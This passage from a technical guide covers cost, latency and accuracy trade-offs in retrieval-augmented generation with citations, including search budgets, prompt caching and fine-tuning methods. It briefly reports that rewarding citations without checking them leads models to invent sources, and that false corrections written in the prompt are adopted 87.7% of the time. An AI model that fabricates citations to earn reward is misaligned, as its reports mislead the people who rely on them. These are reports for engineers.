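By the 13th update, training on new records alone was barely better than never updating, because the cartridge had lost earlier material. Reusing half the old data took about half as much training as starting again and worked at least as well. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so the apparent advantage over training from scratch may be chance. With ordinary RAG, updating a document means replacing the text and indexing it again.

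A simpler option than updating the stored memory is to put the correction in the prompt. Shepard tested this with invented records and questions that required combining two facts. The model used a single correction only about a third of the time, whether it had the outdated text in its prompt or a saved cache of it. Corrections that repeated the question succeeded more than 90% of the time. For the laptop policy, that would mean writing "How long can I keep a laptop? 21 days" instead of "The loan period is now 21 days."

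The same wording makes false corrections persuasive. When Shepard supplied a wrong answer next to the question, the model adopted it 87.7% of the time. A team that uses such corrections therefore has to control who can write them and keep a dated record of each one. An auditor would also need the exact cartridge or add-on, and the version of the documents it was built from, to reproduce an answer.

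Deleting information is similarly difficult. Hardalov and colleagues warn that cartridges may retain private details in a form that is hard to inspect or redact. If each document has its own cartridge, a team can delete that cartridge. The low accuracy on absent patient records suggests that little remains in the other cartridges, although multiple-choice accuracy is a weak test for leaks. If one cartridge covers the whole corpus, the safe course is to remove the document and train a new cartridge from scratch, because updating the old one may preserve the details.

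## Setting a budget for cost and response time

Loops that search, check and rewrite make several model calls for each question, and the user waits for all of them. A budget is a fixed limit on model calls, searches, tokens or time for one question. To set one, a team needs to know how much each extra round adds to the cost and response time, and how much it improves the answers.

### What each round costs

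Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Suppose a loop runs *B* rounds. In each round it sends *I* tokens of instructions and question, adds *P* tokens of new passages, and gets back a draft of *O* tokens. If every round starts with a fresh prompt, the totals are:

input = *B* × (*I* + *P*)

output = *B* × *O*

AGREE works this way, so its four calls use about four times the tokens of one. Many agents instead keep all the earlier passages and drafts in the prompt. The output is the same, but the input becomes:

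input = *B* × *I* + *P* × *B*(*B* + 1)/2 + *O* × *B*(*B* − 1)/2

The last two terms grow roughly with the square of *B*, because the model rereads the old material in every round. The cost per question is then:

cost = input × input price + output × output price + *B* × search fee

The example below uses 1,000 tokens of instructions, 4,000 tokens of new passages per round and drafts of 500 tokens. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a fee of 0.25 cents per file search. Costs are in cents per question.

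| Rounds | Input tokens if passages stay | Fresh prompt each round | Passages stay | Passages stay, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 14,500 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 47,000 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.9 |

Four rounds with all the passages cost seven times as much as one, or $12,400 instead of $1,750 for 100,000 questions a month. Token prices for GPT-6.2 Astra are four times as high, so one, two and four rounds would cost 6.3, 16.1 and 46.6 cents per question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices as Astra's. Four rounds with the cheaper model therefore cost less than two with either stronger model, and a team should compare the two before paying for a stronger model.

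Real bills are often higher than this, partly because reasoning models produce hidden text before they answer, which providers bill as output. If Sol wrote 2,000 reasoning tokens before each 500-token draft, a single round would cost 3.8 cents instead of 1.8. Long web pages also raise the bill. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates 2,500 tokens for an average page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. Reading one such paper with Fable 5.2 costs a dollar, and the charge recurs in every later round if the paper stays in the prompt. Developers can cap how many tokens Anthropic's page-fetching tool returns.

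Checking a draft can cost very little by comparison. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, so checking five claims against 1,000 tokens of evidence each would cost about 0.05 cents. A team would first have to audit how accurately Luna judges whether evidence supports a claim.

### What caching saves

With prompt caching, the provider saves intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later call starts with the same text. Storing text costs more than reading it once without caching, but rereading it is cheap. For GPT-6.2 Sol, storing a million tokens for 30 minutes costs $2.50 and rereading them costs $0.10. With most of Anthropic's models, caching for five minutes pays off after one reuse, and caching for an hour after two.

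In the example, caching cuts the cost of four rounds from 12.4 to 7.9 cents. It makes a single round slightly more expensive, because no later round reuses the stored text.

Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. Fixed instructions should therefore come first, then passages in the order the system found them, with new material at the end. A loop that moves cited passages to the front, as AGREE does, loses much of the saving.

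Traffic also affects the budget. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026) compares two ways of answering questions about an invented bicycle factory. One system put the full documentation, about 17,000 tokens, into every prompt, while the other used an agent that looked up notes and tables as needed. The agent read only about a third as many distinct tokens, but it re-sent its growing prompt over 11 to 15 turns.

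At Sol's prices, reading the full documentation would cost 3.4 cents without caching and 0.17 cents from the cache. Sending everything may therefore be cheaper than having the agent search selectively when questions arrive steadily, but the agent is cheaper when there is only one question every few hours.

### How long the user waits

When each round has to finish before the next begins, the total time is roughly:

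time = *B* × (search + delay before the first token + *O* / writing speed + check)

Suppose a search takes 0.5 seconds, the first token arrives after 1 second, the model writes 100 tokens a second, and the check takes 0.5 seconds. A 500-token draft then takes 5 seconds to write, and the whole round takes 7. Two rounds take 14 seconds and four take 28. These figures are made up, so a team would need to replace them with its own measurements.

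Writing takes up most of the time here, so the main way to save time is to have the model write less. If it wrote only a 50-token search query in each of the first three rounds, four rounds would take 13 seconds instead of 28, but there would be no intermediate drafts to check. Context-aware decoding would add time, since it took about 1.7 to 2 times as long in the timed tests. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the cost.

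Some users can wait much longer than the average response time. Suppose a loop stops as soon as every claim has support, and 60% of questions finish after one round, 25% after two and 15% after four. The average wait is 12 seconds, but about one user in seven waits 28 seconds. Those users' questions also account for nearly half the total cost if the passages stay in the prompt without caching.

Individual calls can also stall. If one call in 20 is very slow, a question that needs four calls has a 19% chance of at least one slow call (1 − 0.95⁴). A team should therefore record the time within which 95% of answers arrive, as well as the average.

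Calls that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, and together they take only as long as the slowest. If a draft has three unsupported claims, the system can search for evidence for all three at once. It can also sample four drafts at once and keep the best, as in ALCE's experiment. With Sol, this would cost 6.3 cents without caching and take about as long as one round, but all four drafts would use the same passages, so a fact missing from them would still require another search. VeriCite's 12 calls could run in four consecutive steps, because the calls that judge passages don't depend on each other, and neither do the calls that answer from each passage.

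Showing the first draft while the loop continues makes the system feel faster, but an employee who reads "You can keep a laptop for 30 days" after 7 seconds may close the page before the correction to 14 days arrives. It is safer to show only the sentences that have passed the check, or a progress message until the first check is complete. If the system does show a draft, it should label the draft as provisional and point out any later change. The team should then measure the time to both the first visible text and the final answer.

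### Limits the software enforces and limits in the prompt

A developer can state a limit in the prompt, enforce it in software, or do both. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, did both with BCAS (Budget-Constrained Agentic Search), a program for testing search agents. BCAS shows the model how many searches and tokens remain. When the searches run out, it removes the search tool, so the model has to answer from the information it already has.

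Stating the limit in the prompt can help the model plan. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents that could see their remaining budget achieved comparable accuracy with fewer tool calls and at lower cost than agents that couldn't. The model can still exceed a stated limit, so guaranteeing a maximum cost requires enforcing the limit as well.

Enforced limits can cut off useful work. McCleary and Ghawaly left OpenAI's o4-mini out of their tests of tight token limits because its hidden reasoning counts towards the limit, and the software might have stopped the model before it finished reasoning. In the bicycle-factory study, an agent limited to 10 tool calls ran out on 118 of 258 questions before it had answered on its own. A good compromise is to enforce a limit on searches, tell the agent how much of its budget remains, and reserve enough tokens and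 time for a final answer. Dragic and colleagues told their agent its budget at the start and warned it once it had used about 80%.

### How many searches are worth paying for

McCleary and Ghawaly tested BCAS with six models from 2024 and 2025 on about 500 questions from each of three datasets. TriviaQA questions often need only one document, while HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions need several. Each search returned five passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

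| Model and questions | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, TriviaQA | 54.51 | 64.78 | 71.07 | 85.98 |
| DeepSeek V3, HotpotQA | 60.95 | 72.02 | 80.48 | 77.94 |
| DeepSeek V3, 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.07 | 23.16 | 25.97 | 36.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 85.74 | 85.74 | 84.49 | 86.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 66.38 | 74.30 | 78.16 | 80.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.62 | 38.97 | 41.97 | 54.39 |

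McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that gains level off after about three searches. This holds on HotpotQA, where the average score across the six models rose by 19 points between one and three searches and then stayed flat. (DeepSeek V3's fall from 80.48 to 77.94 is about 12 questions and could be chance.) On the other two datasets, three searches gave most of the gain, but removing the limit added another 5 points on average on TriviaQA (15 for DeepSeek V3) and 6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. GPT-4.1-mini hardly needed more than one search on TriviaQA, so the same limit can be wasteful for one model and too tight for another.

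Improving search results can be an alternative to searching more. On HotpotQA, McCleary and Ghawaly first tested keyword search with no limit on the number of searches. Combining it with search by meaning (hybrid search) raised accuracy by an average of 6.36 points. In a third version, hybrid search found 100 candidates, a small model re-ranked them, and the top five went into the prompt. This version beat keyword search by 9.29 points, so re-ranking accounts for about 3. The gain over keyword search ranged from 1.10 points for o4-mini to 17.86 for Qwen 3 14B. Re-ranking adds some work to each search but no extra round with the main model.

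Asking the model to plan before searching added 5.69 points on average on HotpotQA. Having it also review its progress raised o4-mini's score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 38.12% to 63.20%, but lowered Gemma 3 27B's score on TriviaQA from 79.25% to 64.11%.

The right limit also depends on what counts as a call. In Dragic and colleagues' agent, each call was a small step, such as listing linked notes or reading one note. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, accuracy was 63.6% with a limit of 10 calls, rose steeply as the limit increased to 30, and then levelled off. With a limit of 30, the agent took about 13 turns on average, and only 11 of the 258 questions ran out of calls. Few questions would use the extra calls if the limit were raised from 30 to 50, so the average cost would rise little, but the longest possible wait would increase with no measurable gain in accuracy.

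Earlier work at Google tested much larger budgets. In *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash between 16,000 and 5 million input tokens per question. Their method, IterDRAG, puts worked examples in the prompt and has the model split a question into simpler ones. It runs a search for each simpler question and answers it before moving to the next, for up to five rounds.

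With the smallest budget, splitting questions lowered the score on HotpotQA from 49.2% with ordinary RAG to 44.4% with IterDRAG. On 2WikiMultihopQA, IterDRAG's score rose from 43.8% with 16,000 tokens to 74.6% with 128,000, then only to 76.9% with 5 million. At Sol's current price without caching, going from 128,000 to 5 million tokens to gain those last 2.3 points would raise the maximum input cost per question from 26 cents to $10.

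Yue and colleagues describe the gains as almost linear in the order of magnitude of the token budget. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds a similar number of points, so each further point takes far more tokens than the last.

### Choosing each step by its value

A fixed limit treats every question alike. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built a controller that decides at each step whether more searching is worth the cost. It chooses among three actions: searching, breaking the question down to find a missing link, and answering. For each one it calculates:

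value per unit of budget = max(0, expected progress + clues from the question − budget penalty) / cost

The expected progress is based on the model's own assessment of the search so far, using clues such as whether the question needs several linked facts and whether the agent is repeating itself. The budget penalty makes further searches less attractive as calls or tokens run low. Fixed rules then block some choices, such as answering a multi-part question before searching enough.

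In an invented example, searching has a cost of 1 and answering has a cost of 0.5. At the start, searching has an expected progress of 0.6 and no penalty, so it scores 0.6. Answering has an expected progress of only 0.1, because there is little evidence yet, and scores 0.2. The controller selects searching. After two searches, the penalty on searching has reached 0.3, so its score falls to 0.3. The agent now has better evidence, so the expected progress from answering rises to 0.3 and its score to 0.6, and the controller selects answering.

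The second stage may replace that answer with a refined version drawn from the same evidence, but only in low-risk cases, such as a reversed yes or no, a choice between two options, or an incomplete name or number. It keeps the original if the question involved a comparison or an unresolved link between facts. This stage makes no further searches or model calls.

Fang and colleagues tested the controller with Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4-Mini on four sets of multi-step questions. The budgets ranged from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens, and any answer that exceeded its budget counted as a failure. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the expected answer. On average, the controller beat BAVT, the search method it builds on, by 5.3 points (95% interval 4.2 to 6.4). It beat three other methods by 12 to 30 points.

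The strict budget limits account for much of the larger gaps. With Qwen3-32B on the smallest budget, the controller averaged 16.3, while BATS, the budget-aware method from the 2025 paper on tool use, averaged 2.5. On the largest budget, the controller scored 58.8 and BATS scored 57.8. A controller like this is therefore most useful when the budget is very tight.

Fang and colleagues also removed parts of the first stage one at a time, using Qwen3-32B with two calls and 300 tokens. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

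| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| BAVT | 40.5 |
| Full controller | 52.3 |
| No budget penalty | 38.3 |
| No clues from the question | 39.5 |
| No fixed rules | 40.3 |
| No division by cost | 41.0 |

Removing any one part eliminated nearly all of the gain, and removing the budget penalty did the most harm. The parts may depend on each other, or the hand-set weights may suit only the full combination. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the relative gains over BAVT were smaller, from 5.7% to 18.4%. The second stage contributed none of that gain on HotpotQA and between 13% and 42% of it on the other three datasets.

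Some of the second stage's corrections, such as changing "3,677" to "3,677 seated" and "NBA" to "National Basketball Association", would make little difference to a reader. Such edits bring an answer closer to the reference wording without making it more accurate. The caution about rewriting is more useful for grounded answers.

The controller also took less time per question than BAVT, averaging 15.23 seconds instead of 20.91, mainly because it avoided unproductive steps. Fang and colleagues report only average times, so the slowest answers may not have improved as much.

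### Longer reasoning without documents

Another way to use the budget is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested this on 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered factual questions without documents or search. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce the share of wrong answers. Accuracy barely changed when o4-mini reasoned more than eight times as long.

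The number of wrong answers changed mostly because the models declined more or fewer questions. With longer reasoning, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini's share fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the errors that disappeared were replaced by declined questions, not correct answers.

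In one example, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. A grounded system could make the same mistake if it reasoned for longer when a passage was missing.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the lack of improvement. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from other facts. If the model didn't learn such a fact in training, more computation by the same model can't supply it, but a search might.

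Very short reasoning limits can still reduce accuracy. Gemini 2.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points when its limit went from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because it often couldn't finish its reasoning within the lower limit. Reasoning may also be more useful when the prompt already contains the necessary facts and the model has to combine them, but this study did not test that case.

### More searches can weaken citations

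Extra searches can make citations worse even when they bring in relevant pages. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had agents write research reports with web citations and varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. Another model then judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on the right topic more than 92% of the time.

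Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. Part of it may come from the scoring. Each citation is applied to every uncited sentence before it in the same passage, so the score would fall if deeper searches led to longer reports with fewer citations per sentence. The fall for GPT-5.4 is still too large to ignore, and the result is a reason to measure citations at every budget level. But it doesn't show that a second search does harm, since long research reports also differ from short answers about a company handbook.

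### A stopping procedure

The studies of search budgets by McCleary and Ghawaly, Fang et al., Dragic et al., and Yue et al. scored only answers, not whether citations supported them. Zhao et al. also scored only answers, and gave their models no documents to cite. Onweller et al. scored citations but not whether the report answered the question. Ye et al. measured both correctness and citations for AGREE, but only with all four rounds or with no extra rounds.

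A team therefore has to find its own limit. It can run its fixed questions with one, two, three and four rounds, and add cost, average time and 95th-percentile time to its usual measurements. The limit should be the smallest number of rounds after which the improvement no longer justifies the cost and the wait. For each live question, the system can then follow these steps:

1. Search, write a draft and check every claim against its cited passages. Save the draft.
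2. Stop if every claim has support and the draft answers the whole question.
3. Stop if the system has reached its limit on rounds or cost, or if the time left is shorter than a slow round, using the 95th-percentile time.
4. Otherwise, turn each unsupported claim or missing part into a neutral question and search for all of them in parallel. Stop if the searches return nothing new.
5. Write and check a new draft. Keep it only if it answers more of the question or has fewer unsupported claims, and has not lost supported facts from the saved draft. If it is no better, stop. If it is better, save it and return to step 2.
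6. On stopping, return the saved draft without its unsupported claims, or with a clear label on them. If the main answer has no support, decline to answer.

Suppose an employee asks how long laptop loans last and whether they can renew one. The deadline is 20 seconds, and a slow round takes 9 seconds. The first draft is ready after 7 seconds. It includes the 14-day limit with a good citation, but also an unsupported claim that staff can renew twice. The remaining 13 seconds are enough for another slow round, so the system searches for "How many times can staff renew a laptop loan?" The second draft, ready after 14 seconds, has the correct limit of one renewal and cites the rule, and the system stops. If the search had found nothing, the system would have returned the 14-day limit and told the employee that it could not find the renewal rule.

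## Fine-tuning beforehand as the alternative

Search loops and extra checks require extra computation for every question. Fine-tuning moves some of that work to before deployment, so the deployed model may need shorter prompts and fewer calls. A team usually collects answers with good citations, trains the model to reproduce them, then adds a second round of training that favours better answers over worse ones.

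### Collecting answers to learn from

Few organisations have thousands of hand-checked answers with citations, so researchers often have a stronger model write them. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, built a training set this way for their system, FRONT:

1. Take 11,725 questions that people had typed into Google, search a large web archive for each one, and keep the five best passages.
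2. Have ChatGPT answer each question from its passages, with citations.
3. Remove the answers that ChatGPT judges uninformative.
4. Have another model score each statement 1 for full support from its cited passages, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Remove answers that average below 0.8.

Filtering left 8,098 answers, or 69%. The scoring model was trained on 8,834 human judgements that Liu and colleagues collected in their 2023 test of commercial search products. Training on the filtered answers produced better citations than training on the larger unfiltered set. Citations also kept improving as the training set grew from 2,000 to 8,000 answers.

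Other projects used less data. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes training on 500 hand-annotated samples and about 1,000 that a model had filtered.

### Supervised and preference training

In FRONT's first stage, the model learns to copy supporting quotations from the passages and then write a cited answer. For the laptop question, it would first quote "Laptop loans last 14 days" from P1 and then state the limit. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the quotations and answers in the training set.

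The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers that follow the same quotations. The good answer comes from the filtered set. The bad one comes from a weaker model, LLaMA-2-7B, working from a prompt, and often doesn't fit the quotations. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(good) / *p*₀(good)) − log(*p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad))])

Here *p* is the model's current probability for an answer, *p*₀ is its probability after the first stage, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, with *β* = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. A higher *β* keeps the model closer to its first-stage version, and Huang and colleagues found that citations got worse as they raised it from 0.1 to 0.5.

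The table shows what each stage added. Citation F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Correctness is the share of expected answers or claims found. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ASQA, citation F1 | ASQA, correctness | Reddit, citation F1 | Reddit, correctness | QAMPARI, citation F1 | QAMPARI, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 17.6 | 24.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 12.6 |
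| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, prompted | 53.7 | 29.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained on cited answers only | 65.6 | 40.3 | 41.2 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained to quote first | 67.4 | 39.0 | 46.2 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, both stages (FRONT) | 73.6 | 40.8 | 56.9 | 9.2 | 24.8 | 11.5 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 67.4 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 6.9 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 71.2 | 40.4 | 48.2 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 20.3 |

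The first row overstates the benefit of training, because plain LLaMA-2-7B had not been trained to follow instructions. Compared with the chat version, a fairer baseline, FRONT scored 15 to 40 points higher on citations, but its answers were less complete on the Reddit questions and QAMPARI. Huang and colleagues suggest that QAMPARI's answers, which are lists of names, differ too much from the training answers.

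Self-RAG, a 2023 system from Asai and colleagues, trains a model to decide when to retrieve passages and to assess its own text as it writes. It cited well on ASQA but found few of the expected answers on QAMPARI.

FRONT's quotations also need checking, because human annotators found that only 86% to 94% of those they sampled came from the document named. Software that copies the quotation from the source, as some providers' citation features do, avoids this problem.

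### Choosing what to reward

Reinforcement training scores whatever the model writes instead of using fixed pairs, so the scoring rule has to cover everything the team wants. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns that rewarding citations without checking that the sources exist favours invented ones. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports, with a reward that includes the share of cited sources that exist, how fully the citations support each claim, and whether they are relevant. An uncited claim loses credit only if a judge decides that it needed a citation.

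Rewarding citations alone may not improve the answers. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write an answer, label each citation as correct, unsupported or irrelevant to the question, and then write a corrected answer. The reward depended on label accuracy, citation and answer quality, and whether the correction improved on the first attempt. With Mistral-Orca-7B on ASQA, citation F1 rose from 55.6 with prompting to 84.9 with this training, and correctness rose from 40.2% to 43.1%. Both also rose on the Reddit questions.

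FineRef started from only four annotated examples, but GPT-4o wrote the initial corrections. Its much-quoted lead over GPT-4 is over the June 2023 version. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't necessarily make its citations faithful, since the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested cited sources no more faithfully than the original model.

### Citation markers that represent a passage

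To an ordinary model, the "2" in a citation marker is just a number, and training has to teach it to connect that number with the second passage each time. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, build the connection into the model:

1. Each citation marker becomes a single token. The list of numbers that represents it is the average of the lists for all the tokens in its passage.
2. As the model writes, a small classifier reads its activations and decides whether the next token should be a word or a citation.
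3. For a citation, the model converts its activations into a list of the same length and compares it with each passage's average. The closest match gets the highest probability.

Suppose the averages are (2, 1) for passage A and (0, 3) for passage B, and the converted activations are (1, 0). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, which convert to probabilities of 88% and 12%.

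The training loss adds up four kinds of error:

loss = word errors + 0.2 × wrong passage + 0.1 × wrong choice between word and citation + 0.1 × too little attention to earlier citations

The last term encourages the model to draw on the cited passage when generating the words after a citation. Removing the passage averages hurt results the most, cutting citation F1 on ASQA from 75.3 to 48.8.

Yu and colleagues compared C2-Cite with prompting, revision and other fine-tuning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. AAR has the model revise its own answer. Citation-Enhanced looks for evidence for each sentence and regenerates the answer until every sentence has support. Blueprint plans the answer first. The scores use the same measures as the previous table.

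| Method | ASQA, citation F1 | ASQA, correctness | Reddit, citation F1 | Reddit, correctness | QAMPARI, citation F1 | QAMPARI, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.9 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| Prompt with summaries | 68.1 | 23.5 | 38.4 | 9.4 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| Prompt with short extracts | 67.8 | 20.2 | 48.4 | 6.8 | 29.3 | 7.7 |
| AAR | 42.2 | 38.9 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 23.1 | 8.1 |
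| Citation-Enhanced | 35.2 | 31.0 | 26.6 | 10.7 | 26.9 | 4.2 |
| Blueprint | 69.9 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 10.5 | 26.2 | 3.4 |
| Self-RAG | 47.0 | 27.4 | 44.4 | 10.6 | 27.4 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.1 | 41.2 | 25.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| FRONT | 72.0 | 42.8 | 51.2 | 9.8 | 27.6 | 9.5 |
| C2-Cite | 75.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 | 10.7 | 29.6 | 13.8 |

C2-Cite had the best citations on all three sets, but better citations did not always come with better answers. On QAMPARI, giving the model short extracts doubled citation F1 relative to the plain prompt but cut correctness by more than half. C2-Cite also found fewer of the expected answers there than the plain prompt. The paper's headline gain of 17.4% in correctness is relative to FRONT. Average correctness over the three sets was 24.3% for C2-Cite and 22.1% for the plain prompt.

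Fine-tuning can also make citations worse. The model in the "ordinary fine-tuning" row was trained on the same data as C2-Cite, yet its citation F1 on ASQA and the Reddit questions was lower than with the plain prompt. Qian and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared VeriCite with APO, a method that combines supervised and preference training. Averaged over four question sets, APO's citation F1 was 4 to 16 points below plain prompting on all five models they tested.

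VeriCite, which leaves the model frozen, reached 77.7 on ASQA and 59.1 on the Reddit questions with Llama3-8B-Instruct. Both scores are higher than C2-Cite's, although C2-Cite's answers on ASQA were more often correct (48.8% against 41.6%). These scores don't establish which method is better, because the plain prompt scored 69.5 on ASQA in one paper and 57.9 in the other, a difference far larger than the gap between VeriCite and C2-Cite.

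### Stronger models may gain less

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four open models of up to 32 billion parameters on about 900 examples. The models learned to judge each passage, identify any conflict between passages, and then answer or decline. The paper tested them on 736 questions, 128 of which could not be answered from the passages.

In the table, grounding is the share of claims that have both a citation and support from a passage. Refusal F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. Both run from 0 to 1.

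| Model and prompt | Grounding, untuned | Grounding, tuned | Refusal F1, untuned | Refusal F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1,965 words | 0.617 | 0.838 | 0.429 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 40 words | 0.031 | 0.837 | 0.031 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 1,965 words | 0.851 | 0.812 | 0.367 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 40 words | 0.108 | 0.822 | 0.015 | 0.911 |

With the detailed prompt, tuning greatly improved the smaller model's grounding but not the larger one's. The near-zero scores with the short prompt are partly due to missing citations, because that prompt doesn't describe the citation format.

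Tuning still helped the larger model decide when to answer. With the detailed prompt, Qwen2.5-32B refused 31 of the 128 unanswerable questions before tuning and all of them after, but its needless refusals among the other 608 questions rose from 10 to 27. Some of this gain may come from the model recognising a familiar kind of question, because the unanswerable questions in training and testing came from the same published collection.

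*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) also found smaller gains in larger models, though for a different skill, reasoning about code. Tuning added 55.6 points to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 41.3 points to one with 7 billion and 24.6 points to one with 32 billion. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare tuned and untuned versions of a current frontier model on citations, so the size of any benefit for such a model is unknown.

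### How many queries pay for the training

If the two routes give equally good answers, the number of queries needed to recover the training cost is:

break-even queries = training cost / saving per query

AGREE's tuned model used about 1,590 fewer tokens per question than prompting with worked examples. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, this saves $0.00159 per query. If training costs $500, the savings would cover it after about 314,000 queries ($500 / $0.00159), or about ten months at 1,000 queries a day.

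Changing one assumption can move this number a long way. The prices below are also illustrative, with output tokens at $5 per million.

| Change to the example | Break-even queries |
|---|---|
| None | 314,000 |
| The provider caches the worked examples at one-twentieth of the price | 6.3 million |
| Preparing data and testing cost another $4,500 | 3.1 million |
| Hosting the tuned model costs an extra $300 a month for six months | 1.4 million |
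| The tuned model writes 200 more tokens per answer | 847,000 |
| Tuning also removes three calls, each with 5,000 input and 500 output tokens | 21,000 |

The table uses the same caching discount as GPT-6.2 Sol. At that discount, a team with steady traffic will rarely recover the training cost just by shortening the prompt. Replacing several calls with one saves much more, if the single answer is as good.

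Longer answers can cancel the entire saving. At these prices, 318 extra output tokens cost as much as the 1,590 input tokens saved. The tuned models from Mishra and colleagues could use a much shorter prompt, but their outputs were 4.6 to 8.6 times as long as direct answers because they included the reasoning.

The team also has to break even before the model is obsolete. If it retrains every six months, it needs about 52,000 queries a month to recover each $500. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, 2026. Under a newer schedule, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their tuned versions shut down on January 14, 2027. New customers already can't start self-serve training jobs, and existing customers won't be able to from January 6, 2027. Someone who finished tuning GPT-4.1 on January 5 would have nine days to use it. A team that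 tunes a downloadable model can keep it as long as it likes, but has to pay for hosting.

### Data, access and upkeep

Cost is only one difference between the routes.

| | Frozen model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test questions, and training questions for some methods | Usually hundreds or thousands of cited answers, plus test questions |
| Access | A text interface for prompts, searches and revision | Full weights, or a provider that offers training |
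| Undoing a change | Restore the old prompt or settings | Remove the LoRA add-on or reload the old weights |
| Forgetting | The stored weights keep what they had | Possible, so other abilities need testing before and after |
| Audit | Model version, prompt, passages and any notes | The same, plus the training data and the exact trained weights |
| Changed documents | Update the search index and check prompts for old facts | Update the index and check for facts learned in training |
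| New base model | Retest, and perhaps rewrite the prompt | Retrain and retest |

A prompt is easier to inspect than a change in weights, but a fine-tuned model can be easier to audit than notes that change after every question.

There is little evidence on whether fine-tuning a model to cite makes it forget other abilities. Yu and colleagues found that training on answers with citations made the model's answers less correct than training on the same data with the citations removed. They suggest that citation markers disrupt the model's normal way of writing. FineRef and C2-Cite report results only for answering questions with citations, so their effect on other abilities is unknown. In the cartridge experiments, LoRA add-ons that stored a whole corpus lowered scores on general knowledge, though learning to cite may require a smaller change to the model.

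When documents change, a model trained only to cite doesn't necessarily need retraining, because the facts are in the search index. But it may also have memorised facts from its training answers. Suppose a company trains a model on its handbook, with many examples stating that laptop loans last 14 days. When the limit changes to 21 days, the search finds the new rule, but the model may still answer "14 days" and cite the new rule.

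Training on public documents, as FRONT does, avoids teaching the model the company's facts. If the team needs to train on its own documents, it can vary the figures in each passage and change the answer to match, so that the model has to read the passage to answer correctly. The team can then use the date-changing test to check whether this worked.

### Combining the two

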